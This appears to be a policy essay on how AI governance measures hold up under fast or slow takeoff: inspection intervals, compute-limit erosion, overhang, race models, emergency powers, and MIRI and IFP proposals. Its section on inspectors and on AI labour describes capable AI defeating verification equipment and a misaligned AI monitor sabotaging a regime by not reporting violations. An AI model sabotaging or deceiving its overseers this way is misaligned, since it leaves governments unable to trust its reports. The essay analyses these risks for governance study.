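The left-hand side is the worst case, in which a country starts cheating the day after an inspection.

Regular inspections stop deterring cheats if a decisive advance takes less time than the gap between visits. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and always spot a violation. If a decisive advance takes two years, they will find the violation with at least 21 months left. Even inspectors who miss a violation half the time would almost certainly catch it, because they would get about eight chances. But if the advance takes 60 days, a cheat who starts the day after a visit will finish about a month before the next one, however skilled and honest the inspectors are.

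More frequent checks help until the response becomes the slow part. The table shows whether governments could act in time at three breakout times.

| Checks and response | Total time, at most | Two-year breakout | 60-day breakout | 20-day breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days, 30 days to respond | 120 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Every 7 days, 30 days to respond | 37 days | In time | In time | Too late |
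| Every day, 30 days to respond | 31 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| Every day, 5 days to respond | 6 days | In time | In time | In time |

Replacing quarterly checks with weekly ones can reveal a violation up to 12 weeks sooner, but moving from weekly to daily checks saves at most six more days. A government that already checks weekly would gain more from deciding in advance how to respond to a violation.

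Surprise visits are a cheaper improvement. If visits come at random, on average every 90 days, the chance of one during a 60-day breakout is 49%, and the chance of one early enough to leave 30 days for a response is 28%. That 28% may be nearly enough to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough, because a country that is caught ends up in a costly race instead of keeping its lead. But deterrence is a much weaker standard than prevention, because at 32%, a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

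The IAEA traditionally set its inspection goals by this logic. It aimed to detect diverted plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year, which was roughly the time a state would need to turn each into a weapon. The time needed to make a weapon barely changes from one decade to the next. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that starts a year later needs only 8.6 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. Inspectors who met a goal of detecting any violation within ten months could therefore still be too late in the second year.

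Delays in responding also shorten the time an agreement can last. When Gan adds two months for the leader to restart its programme, the last date at which both countries would still find the agreement worth keeping moves from month 19 to month 11. More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

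Continuous monitoring would shorten detection time most, but it produces false alarms. If software checks 1,000 data centres every day and is wrong once in 1,000 checks, inspectors will get about one false alarm a day. This is manageable if the first response to an alarm is a phone call and a visit, but dangerous if governments, to save time, have made the first response a return to full-speed development. A fast response therefore needs a mild first step that governments can reverse, such as stopping work at the suspected site for three days.

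How early governments introduce better monitoring may matter more than how good it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect such efforts. If AI makes proliferation grow 43% faster and detection doesn't improve, the chance of undetected proliferation within ten years rises from 16% to 30%. When growth is steep, introducing a better detector two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the improvement twice as large. Nuclear programmes differ from AI projects in many ways, but this result supports starting with crude continuous checks on declared data centres rather than waiting for excellent checks.

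### Could highly capable AI defeat the inspectors?

Frequent checks are little use if a cheat's AI systems can fool the verification equipment. In an appendix to their study of verification, Scher and Thiergart point out that engineers plan against the attackers who exist today. One demanding security standard is based on an operation by about 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars, which very few organisations can mount. Once AI systems match human experts, a state's most important operations might involve 100,000 such systems.

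Some defences could improve just as fast, since AI can also find and repair weaknesses in monitoring software. Hardware is harder to fix. If an AI system finds a flaw in a tamper-proof case, governments may have to replace millions of cases while cheaters already know how to open them. AI could also break cryptography that people now trust. If it found a new way to make advanced chips, a register of the few existing factories would no longer cover every source. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a world with superintelligence will need new verification mechanisms, and that trying to design them now is probably futile.

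An agreement can't safely allow AI that is able to defeat today's verification methods, so a pause has to start before AI reaches that level. If capability rises gradually, inspectors might see their equipment begin to fail and have a year to negotiate a lower limit. If it rises abruptly, AI might go from unable to defeat the equipment to easily able to do so between two meetings. Nobody knows where that level is, which is a reason to pause well below the best guess.

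### When does a slow check do harm?

Suppose a government has emergency plans that would stop half of all attempted breakouts. It then joins an inspection regime that stops 90% of slow breakouts but only 10% of fast ones. If the two work independently, the share of attempts they stop is:

| Protection | Slow breakout | Fast breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans only | 50% | 50% |
| Inspections only | 90% | 10% |
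| Both | 95% | 55% |

The government is safer at either speed if it has both inspectors and emergency plans. But if it lets the plans lapse, its protection against a fast breakout falls from 50% to 10%. This could easily happen, because the same ministry may pay for both, and a run of clean inspection reports makes the plans look unnecessary.

The harm therefore occurs only if inspectors can't detect a fast breakout in time and officials relax because they think inspectors can. Inspectors could prevent this false confidence by stating in every clean report the shortest breakout they would have caught. Governments could also agree that a clean report expires early if progress speeds up. A report that was valid for a year when capability doubled every seven months might be valid for only a few weeks when it doubles every month.

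### Is it dangerous to know who is ahead?

Many proposals would make rivals more open about their AI capabilities, but a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that this could make a race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

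The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

The paper compares three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

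| Race | No team knows anything | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more (*μ* = 2), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (*μ* = 1), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters less (*μ* = 1), lower enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest in all three rows. When teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a narrow lead knows that a rival could overtake it by cutting corners, so it cuts corners first, while a leader with a wide lead can be careful. But AI companies constantly test their own models, which rules out total ignorance and leaves a choice between the last two columns. Of those two, letting teams see each other's capabilities is less safe in the first row, makes no difference in the second and is safer in the third.

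Later researchers have questioned two of the model's assumptions. One is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give the weaker side a chance. In their model, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

e^(*m* *k*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*m* *k*ᵢ) + e^(*m* *k*ⱼ))

where e is the mathematical constant, *k* is a state's score and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. They find that sharing information about capabilities is more dangerous than keeping it private only when small leads are highly decisive. In other races, the main effect of openness is that states discover they are far apart and compete less.

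However, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model in which states decide when to deploy a risky technology, a larger gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. Secrecy can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that uncertainty about German progress pushed the United States to put speed before safety in building the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

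The other questionable assumption is that each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what its rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep developing until they decide to stop for good, and that learn of each other's stop after a delay. If the news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If each would see the other stop at once, and the risk is high enough that each would then want to stop too, that equilibrium no longer exists. But faster news doesn't always help, because when the companies trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, until the news is so fast that waiting gains them nothing.

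These models deal with openness about how capable a rival is and about whether it has stopped. An abrupt takeoff probably makes openness about capability more dangerous, because a lead of a few weeks could become decisive if AI research compounds. It makes openness about stopping more valuable, because there is less time to find out by other means. Inspectors could therefore report whether each side is keeping its promises without reporting which side has the better AI. That would be difficult if the promises were about capability, since a report that one side had reached a limit would also reveal how capable its AI was.

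### Can shared tests speed up AI research?

To test whether AI can do AI research, evaluators have to write research tasks and score the results. Developers can use the same tasks for reinforcement learning. Better techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities would help developers as well as evaluators.

If shared tests made AI research 5% faster over the two years before a takeoff, the takeoff would start about five weeks sooner. That could still be worthwhile if the tests also gave governments five weeks' warning, because five weeks is half of a ten-week takeoff but only a twentieth of the two years before it. If nobody could use the warning, the tests would have made the takeoff start sooner with no benefit.

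The effect may well be smaller than 5%, because companies already write many such tasks of their own. It is most likely to matter if the tasks are public, a program can score them and they measure skill at AI research. Evaluators can reduce it by sharing their methods and results while keeping the tasks secret. Tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown order or lies to its supervisors carry less of this risk, because a developer who trains on them is at least trying to improve safety, although the model may only learn to pass the test.

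### Would emergency powers end with the emergency?

In an AI crisis that leaves no time to consult, a president, a handful of advisers and the heads of two or three companies might make the decisions. Decisions made this way can last much longer than anyone intended. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later, even though American law requires the president to renew it every year. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but by then parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

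AI could make such powers harder to take back, because the people who hold them might also control the most capable systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four paths for governing advanced AI. They judge the risk of bad "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, to be high if the US government races for control of AI, and medium on the other three paths, even the international halt they favour.

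An expiry date on a power helps only if it comes soon enough. A 90-day power would outlast a ten-week takeoff, and by the time it expired, perhaps nobody could refuse to renew it. A two-week limit would be safer, with renewal left to a court or legislature that doesn't hold the power. A legislature with this role would have to be able to meet and vote every two weeks.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development in advance, which they call an "Off Switch". This has an advantage even for people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary, because legislators can decide before a crisis who may use the switch, for how long, and who can overrule those who use it. Without such rules, the people handling the crisis will make those decisions themselves.

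### Can AI labour keep governments up to speed?

The calculations so far assume that AI speeds up while governments stay as slow as they are today. But governments could use AI to read a company's logs as they are written, compare them with what the company has declared, draft an agreement overnight and work through thousands of possible compromises before the diplomats meet. This help would get faster and better as capability rose. If this works, takeoff speed matters much less than the table of inspection times suggests.

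How much time it would save depends on how much of the response people have to do themselves:

response time = human time + other work ÷ speed-up

Suppose governments now need 60 days to respond to a violation, with 45 days for analysis and drafting and 15 for ministers to decide. If AI does the analysis and drafting 20 times as fast, the total falls to about 17 days. That is fast enough to respond within a 60-day breakout, even with weekly inspections. But even faster AI can't cut the total below 15 days unless ministers also decide faster or delegate some decisions in advance.

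Governments would also need sufficiently capable AI systems. If the gap Mills describes persists, an agency that relies on public models would be using AI far weaker than the models it is supposed to monitor. It could ask a company for access to its best internal model, but that model would then be monitoring itself or closely related models.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI system guarding a verification regime might sabotage it. Using systems from two developers provides some protection. If each system fails to report 10% of violations and the failures are independent, only 1% of violations will go unreported by both. If similar training has given the systems the same flaws, they may fail to report nearly the same violations, and the share unreported by both could stay close to 10%.

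Rival governments would also have to trust the AI. An American negotiator is unlikely to accept a Chinese model's verdict, or the reverse. Scher and Thiergart consider an AI inspector that both sides trust and that reveals only its conclusions, but say this would need favourable developments in the technology. They also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. A government that wanted to cheat would have to retrain the AI systems that do its research or manage without them. In 2024 they thought such training was probably feasible for the systems of the time, after a few years of work, but might be as hard as alignment for later systems.

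Before a takeoff begins, officials would also have to prepare to use AI assistance. They need legal permission to use AI systems on secret data, enough compute to run them when every company wants more, and practice at judging their advice. A ministry that first tries an AI analyst during the crisis will spend the first weeks learning whether to trust it.

### Which measures still work?

Most measures can work, become useless or do harm in an abrupt takeoff, depending on how governments set them up. The table lists the most likely result for each measure and the condition that result depends on.

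| Result in an abrupt takeoff | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Incident channel | Companies notice and report incidents within hours, and officials have already agreed what to do |
| Still works | Continuous monitoring of declared data centres | AI can't yet defeat the equipment, and somebody can act on an alarm within days |
| Still works | Evaluators inside AI companies | They test models before internal use, can raise the alarm directly, and the models can't fool the tests |
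| Still works | Automatic pause at a capability threshold | Tests are frequent, and governments can quickly reverse a false alarm |
| Useless | Testing only before release | The most capable models stay inside the company |
| Useless | Inspections every 90 days | The interval plus the response takes longer than a breakout |
| Useless | Annual panels and consensus bodies | The takeoff is shorter than their working cycle, and they have agreed nothing in advance |
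| May do harm | Any check that is too slow | Governments drop other precautions because of it |
| May do harm | Publishing who is ahead | A small lead is decisive and the rivals are hostile |
| May do harm | Shared tests of skill at AI research | Developers train on them, and nobody can use the warning they give |
| May do harm | Emergency powers for a small group | The powers last as long as the takeoff, or the group can renew them itself |

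## Which measures lose value or do harm if transformative AI takes decades?

If transformative AI is decades away, governments have time to finish almost any measure they start, but then they have to keep it useful. A limit on computing power that takes effect in 2028 would still have to work in 2048, when developers will have different algorithms and chips, and few of the people who negotiated it will still be in office.

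### How a fixed compute limit ages

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so many proposals limit training compute instead, counted in operations. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed limit *L* will, after *t* years, let through models that would have needed

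*L* × *r*^*t*

operations at the start. If the requirement halves every year, *r* is 2, and after five years the limit lets through what once took 32 times as much compute.

The real rate is probably much higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an interval of 2× to 200×. The intervals are wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

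The last column below supposes that, on the day a limit takes effect, dangerous models need 1,000 times more compute than it allows.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the limit lets through after five years | Time until the 1,000-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32 times as much | 10 years |
| 3× (an older, widely used estimate) | 243 times | 6 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 100,000 times | 3 years |
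| 50× | 310 million times | Under 2 years |

These rates can't last for decades. If the number of operations needed fell tenfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take a single operation in 24 years, which is absurd. But a limit could become useless long before progress slows.

A compute limit might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes in how developers build and train models, both of which help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, the newer design was 6 times as efficient as the old one in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Developers who can't do large runs would miss most of such gains. However, the paper's experiments were small, so it extrapolates across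 five orders of magnitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the dependence on scale slows progress only slightly by AI companies' measures.

Developers can also improve small models by training them on the output of large ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers could still do this under a new limit, using the large models that already exist.

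### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that is meant to last for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Developers could use up to 10²³ operations to train existing models further. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

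Sixteen H100s, the most that could go unmonitored, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. But after two years of progress at Ho's rate, a week on the same chips would achieve what took 10²⁴ operations at the start. Even if progress were only 3× a year, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

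They therefore want to ban research that would make the limits outdated, including work on more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list. They also want the ban to prevent sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own, equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

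Some progress would continue despite the ban, so a technical body would test newly trained models and propose lower limits if they were too capable. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This protects the treaty from a government that wants looser limits, but it also lets either country bring back the old limit by withholding approval, even if every test showed that the limit was out of date.

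Scher and colleagues admit that "advancements in AI capabilities or development methods could hurt" the efficacy of their proposed treaty. They thought it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments waited. In November 2025, they set the main limit on training a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithms have kept improving at Ho's rate since then, a training run within the limit could now produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3.

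### Scattered chips, longer thinking and old seals

Besides using better algorithms, developers could get around a compute limit by training one model over the internet on many small clusters. A hundred groups with 16 H100s each could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week if training this way lost no speed. It still does, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests distributed training. Each response would be more intrusive than the original rule, and a capable state might still evade it.

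Developers can also move compute from training models to running them. A limit on training doesn't stop a reasoning model from improving its answers by working on a problem for longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the lower rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost 32 cents in five years. A model that seems harmless when a query costs a dollar may be more dangerous when anyone can afford to run it for the equivalent of several years. Governments would then have to monitor use as well as training. Barnett considers use much harder to monitor because a few chips are enough to run a frontier model.

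OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, on enormous amounts of data. A limit on loss should stay useful longer than one on compute, because a model trained with a better algorithm has a lower loss and reaches the limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for roughly this reason.

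But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Companies under a limit on loss would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better training methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the measure, but still welcomes a limit on loss, preferably alongside other measures.

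Monitoring hardware can also become obsolete, because a chip may keep working for years after somebody learns to defeat its monitoring device. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would treat broken chips as working until they had certified their destruction, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could no longer monitor reliably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure monitoring inside chips, and think fitting it to existing chips might take another one or two years. If an attacker broke the design, a replacement could therefore take three to seven years. A treaty that lasts thirty years may need several generations of monitoring hardware, and engineers would have to start on each one while the previous one still worked.

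### The overhang argument

A cap on training may also make AI development more dangerous once the cap ends, because it can create an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that developers have but aren't allowed to use fully. Suppose a cap holds capability constant for five years. Companies keep buying chips to run existing models, and the number they own doubles every year. Researchers also halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, so governments keep lowering the cap to match. When the cap ends, a company can use 32 times as many chips as at the start, with methods 32 times as efficient, so its next model could be trained with about 1,000 times as much effective compute as its last one.

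Without the cap, developers would have spread that jump over five years and several generations of models, and testers could have examined each generation. A cap can therefore turn a gradual takeoff into an abrupt one. Governments that keep lowering the cap end up with a larger overhang than those that leave it alone. The danger is greatest if one country breaks the cap, because only that country then makes the jump.

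OpenAI's recent progress may be a small example. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform*, without claiming to be certain, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, on chips it had accumulated in the meantime. An engineering failure at one company is very different from a treaty, but the result is what the overhang argument predicts.

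One reply is that a cap doesn't bring dangerous AI forward, because without it developers would have used the same chips and methods as soon as they had them. With a cap, the final rise in capabilities is steeper but comes later, and researchers may have used the delay to make alignment easier. This reply is weaker if countries buy extra chips because they expect a cap, and Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

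Governments can also limit the overhang. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. If the number of chips stayed constant and the research ban slowed algorithmic progress to 1.2× a year, the jump after five years would be about 2.5-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Some evidence suggests that a cap on compute would also slow research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

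Governments could lift the cap in stages. If they raised it tenfold every six months and tested the new models each time, they could spread a 1,000-fold jump over a year and a half. This works only if everyone still obeys the rules. MIRI's draft would require a country that leaves to give a year's notice and to surrender or destroy its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race would probably ignore both requirements.

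These replies largely answer the argument when a treaty limits chips and research as well as training. They are much weaker for a cap on training alone, which might be tolerable for six months but would create a dangerous overhang if it lasted ten years.

### When China makes its own chips

Governments can track chips from the factory because so few companies make them. Barnett calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve, and notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. The concentration could easily last if transformative AI takes five years, but is less likely to last if it takes thirty. China already has its own small supply chain. If AI research is fully automated only by 2035, Forethought sees a substantial chance that China will be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Forethought considers China and the United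 States about equally likely to lead by 2045. China may also be able to build factories faster, which would matter more in a late takeoff.

The spread of chipmaking to more countries would weaken some agreements much more than others. An agreement that works by denying chips to outsiders fails once outsiders can buy them elsewhere. MIRI's draft relies partly on denying chips, since only members could buy them from other members. If China could supply itself and friendly countries, it would have less to lose by leaving. An agreement under which the United States and China inspect each other's factories could survive, although inspectors would have more factories to visit.

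Export controls on chipmaking equipment keep the supply chain concentrated for now, which is why Barnett recommends them. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own industry, as Ord has pointed out. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the critical decisions come within five years, but not if they come in 2045.

American negotiators therefore probably have the most to offer and to threaten with in the next few years. But parity might make an agreement easier in one respect, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that keeps it behind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

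### Outdated rules and false alarms

Compute limits can also become too strict. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under American export rules, so Apple could not freely sell it in about fifty countries. The government had already announced a higher limit, but Congress had required a six-month wait before most such increases took effect. Something similar could happen to MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold each year. At that rate, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $36,000 in 2035 and $2,600 in 2045. A rule written for data centres would then cover hobbyists, unless the ban on better chips had slowed the fall in prices.

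Rules about who has power are harder to change than numbers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has never been amended, only recognises countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested one in 1974, so it still can't join as a nuclear power. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over nearly everything. If India or a group of smaller countries were leading AI development in 2045, they would need American and Chinese consent to get an equal say.

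Warnings can lose their force as well. Suppose officials in 2027 give equal weight to two groups of forecasters, one of which puts the chance of transformative AI by 2032 at 80% and the other at 10%. If 2032 passes without it, the probability that the first group was right falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

If the first group had said 30%, it would still be at 44%. The officials are right to trust the confident group less, but they may also stop listening to anyone who gives a similar warning. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the director of the health agency that had urged the campaign lost his job. Officials who remember a case like that may wait too long the next time. Warnings tied to what AI can do last longer than warnings tied to a year, which expire when the year ends.

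Institutions that go unused are easy to close. In 2007, the UN Security Council ended its commission for inspecting Iraq's weapons and the commission's roster of several hundred trained experts. Hotlines are also easy to close, because people who have never needed one may see little reason to pay for its upkeep.

Meanwhile, restraint may become less popular. Barnett expects companies, armed forces and ordinary people to depend more on AI, and investors to put more money into projects that assume continued progress. A government that adopts a limit early faces less opposition from these groups at first, but it then has to defend the limit against them for decades.

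### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly avoid such restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for societies to adapt, as they did to electricity. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments will need ever more intrusive enforcement to stop more people from building it. Restriction also leaves AI in the hands of a few companies, which makes each of them a single point of failure and gives everyone else less practice in defending themselves.

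They favour resilience, which means many overlapping defences that don't depend on keeping AI scarce. Email filters can stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Software developers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight Institute essay, argues again against restriction.

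Compute limits become less effective over time, which supports this argument. Barnett accepts that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, and concludes that governments should act before that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead build defences that still work afterwards. Restrictions also do more economic damage the longer they last. If better AI would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, a twenty-year halt would leave the world economy about 18% smaller than it would have been without the halt.

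Scher and colleagues reply that defence may not be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour the attacker however long defenders prepare. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, AI may be able to attack power grids and hospitals before their operators have secured them all. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had thought to defend against.

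The second of these points is much weaker if timelines are long, because operators would have twenty years to secure their systems. The other two don't depend on the date. Resilience is therefore a better strategy the longer transformative AI takes, but a late takeoff could still be abrupt, and even ordinary defences built over twenty years might then fail within weeks. Governments that rely on resilience would still need a way to notice when AI research begins to accelerate.

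### What governments gain from more time

Most of the skills an AI treaty needs improve with practice. The United States set up an inspection agency for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the same agency was ready when a larger treaty, START, brought hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. AI inspectors could learn on a small agreement, perhaps one covering a few data centres, and make their first mistakes while little depends on their work.

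Scher and colleagues describe how a full treaty might grow step by step. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Next, they would exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and notify each other of large training runs. They would then test ways to check how chips are used, and only after that adopt binding limits. If each of the three steps before the limits took three years, the limits would come after nine. That is far too slow if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but if it takes decades, governments could find out which checks work before depending on them.

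The field of AI safety would have time to grow too. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eighteen more years at those rates would make it between 6 and 55 times as large, although it could also shrink or lose its sense of purpose. Governments could also draw on up to eighteen more years of progress in science, philosophy and institutional design.

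Forethought expects that a strong AI safety community in China will take a long time to build, and China's attitude to safety is more likely to be decisive if transformative AI comes late. Training Chinese safety researchers today is likely to achieve little by 2028, but by 2045 those researchers may be running laboratories or advising ministers in the country that leads the field.

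## Can one set of measures serve both short and long timelines?

Training Chinese safety researchers is useful mainly if transformative AI comes late, while an emergency pause is useful mainly if transformative AI comes soon. A government that doesn't know when it will come could look for measures that are useful in both cases. Some recent proposals are meant to provide them.

### Five criteria for acting now

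In its response to the pacing letter, IFP sets out five criteria for policies that the United States should adopt now. A policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

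Of the five criteria, only the one about unlikely risks bears on long timelines, because a policy that meets it is worth having even if AI takes decades. None of the five covers when a policy will be ready, so a government could choose a measure that meets them all and still finish it too late. IFP's 23 recommendations therefore need the lead-time test as well.

IFP recommends a consortium in which AI companies, philanthropists and the US government's AI testing centre would develop verification technology together. It would fund research teams, give them AI hardware for experiments, and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can check. IFP also suggests a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not train them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another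 team had cheated. IFP admits that real spies would be better at cheating, but the contest could still expose flaws long before a treaty depends on the equipment.

The consortium would be useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous. Companies could use its methods to show one another that they hadn't trained their models on, say, research into making viruses more dangerous. It would be less useful on short timelines, because a working data centre would probably take several rounds of prototypes. If governments make a deal before the technology is ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking, and it recommends that the agencies get better at tracking foreign computing power. Together, the two recommendations cover a wider range of timelines than either alone.

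IFP also concedes that foreign governments may trust the technology less if the US government helps develop it, but thinks starting quickly probably matters more than international support. That is reasonable if the first deal comes in 2028. But if it comes in 2040, there would have been plenty of time to bring in Chinese engineers, and a Chinese government that first sees the device when it is finished may want years to take it apart.

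Another recommendation is to give the testing centre at least $84 million a year. It now gets $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). More staff could test models for cyber and biological dangers whether or not AI research is automated, so the money would still be useful on long timelines. On short timelines, its usefulness depends on how quickly Congress can provide it and the centre can hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding.

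The difficulty is the criterion on misuse. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. ABC News reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being close to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

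IFP wants the centre to have both autonomy and a direct line to a senior official. In an abrupt takeoff, the direct line could save days. But a centre that reports only to the White House can't warn anyone else if the White House ignores it, and over twenty years several administrations would be tempted to keep its warnings private. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the centre to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

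Using the dialogue with China, as IFP recommends, would be much cheaper. IFP wants the two governments to develop common guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to start discussing which verification technologies they would use and where. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent has said the talks will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in control of them. Assessment before deployment would miss models that companies keep for internal use, so IFP's agenda is better suited to an abrupt takeoff.

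IFP also favors tighter export controls, and estimates that policy could at best extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful if AI comes soon. But export controls become less useful on long timelines, and tightening them would give China another reason to distrust the talks.

### Building the capacity to act before deciding how

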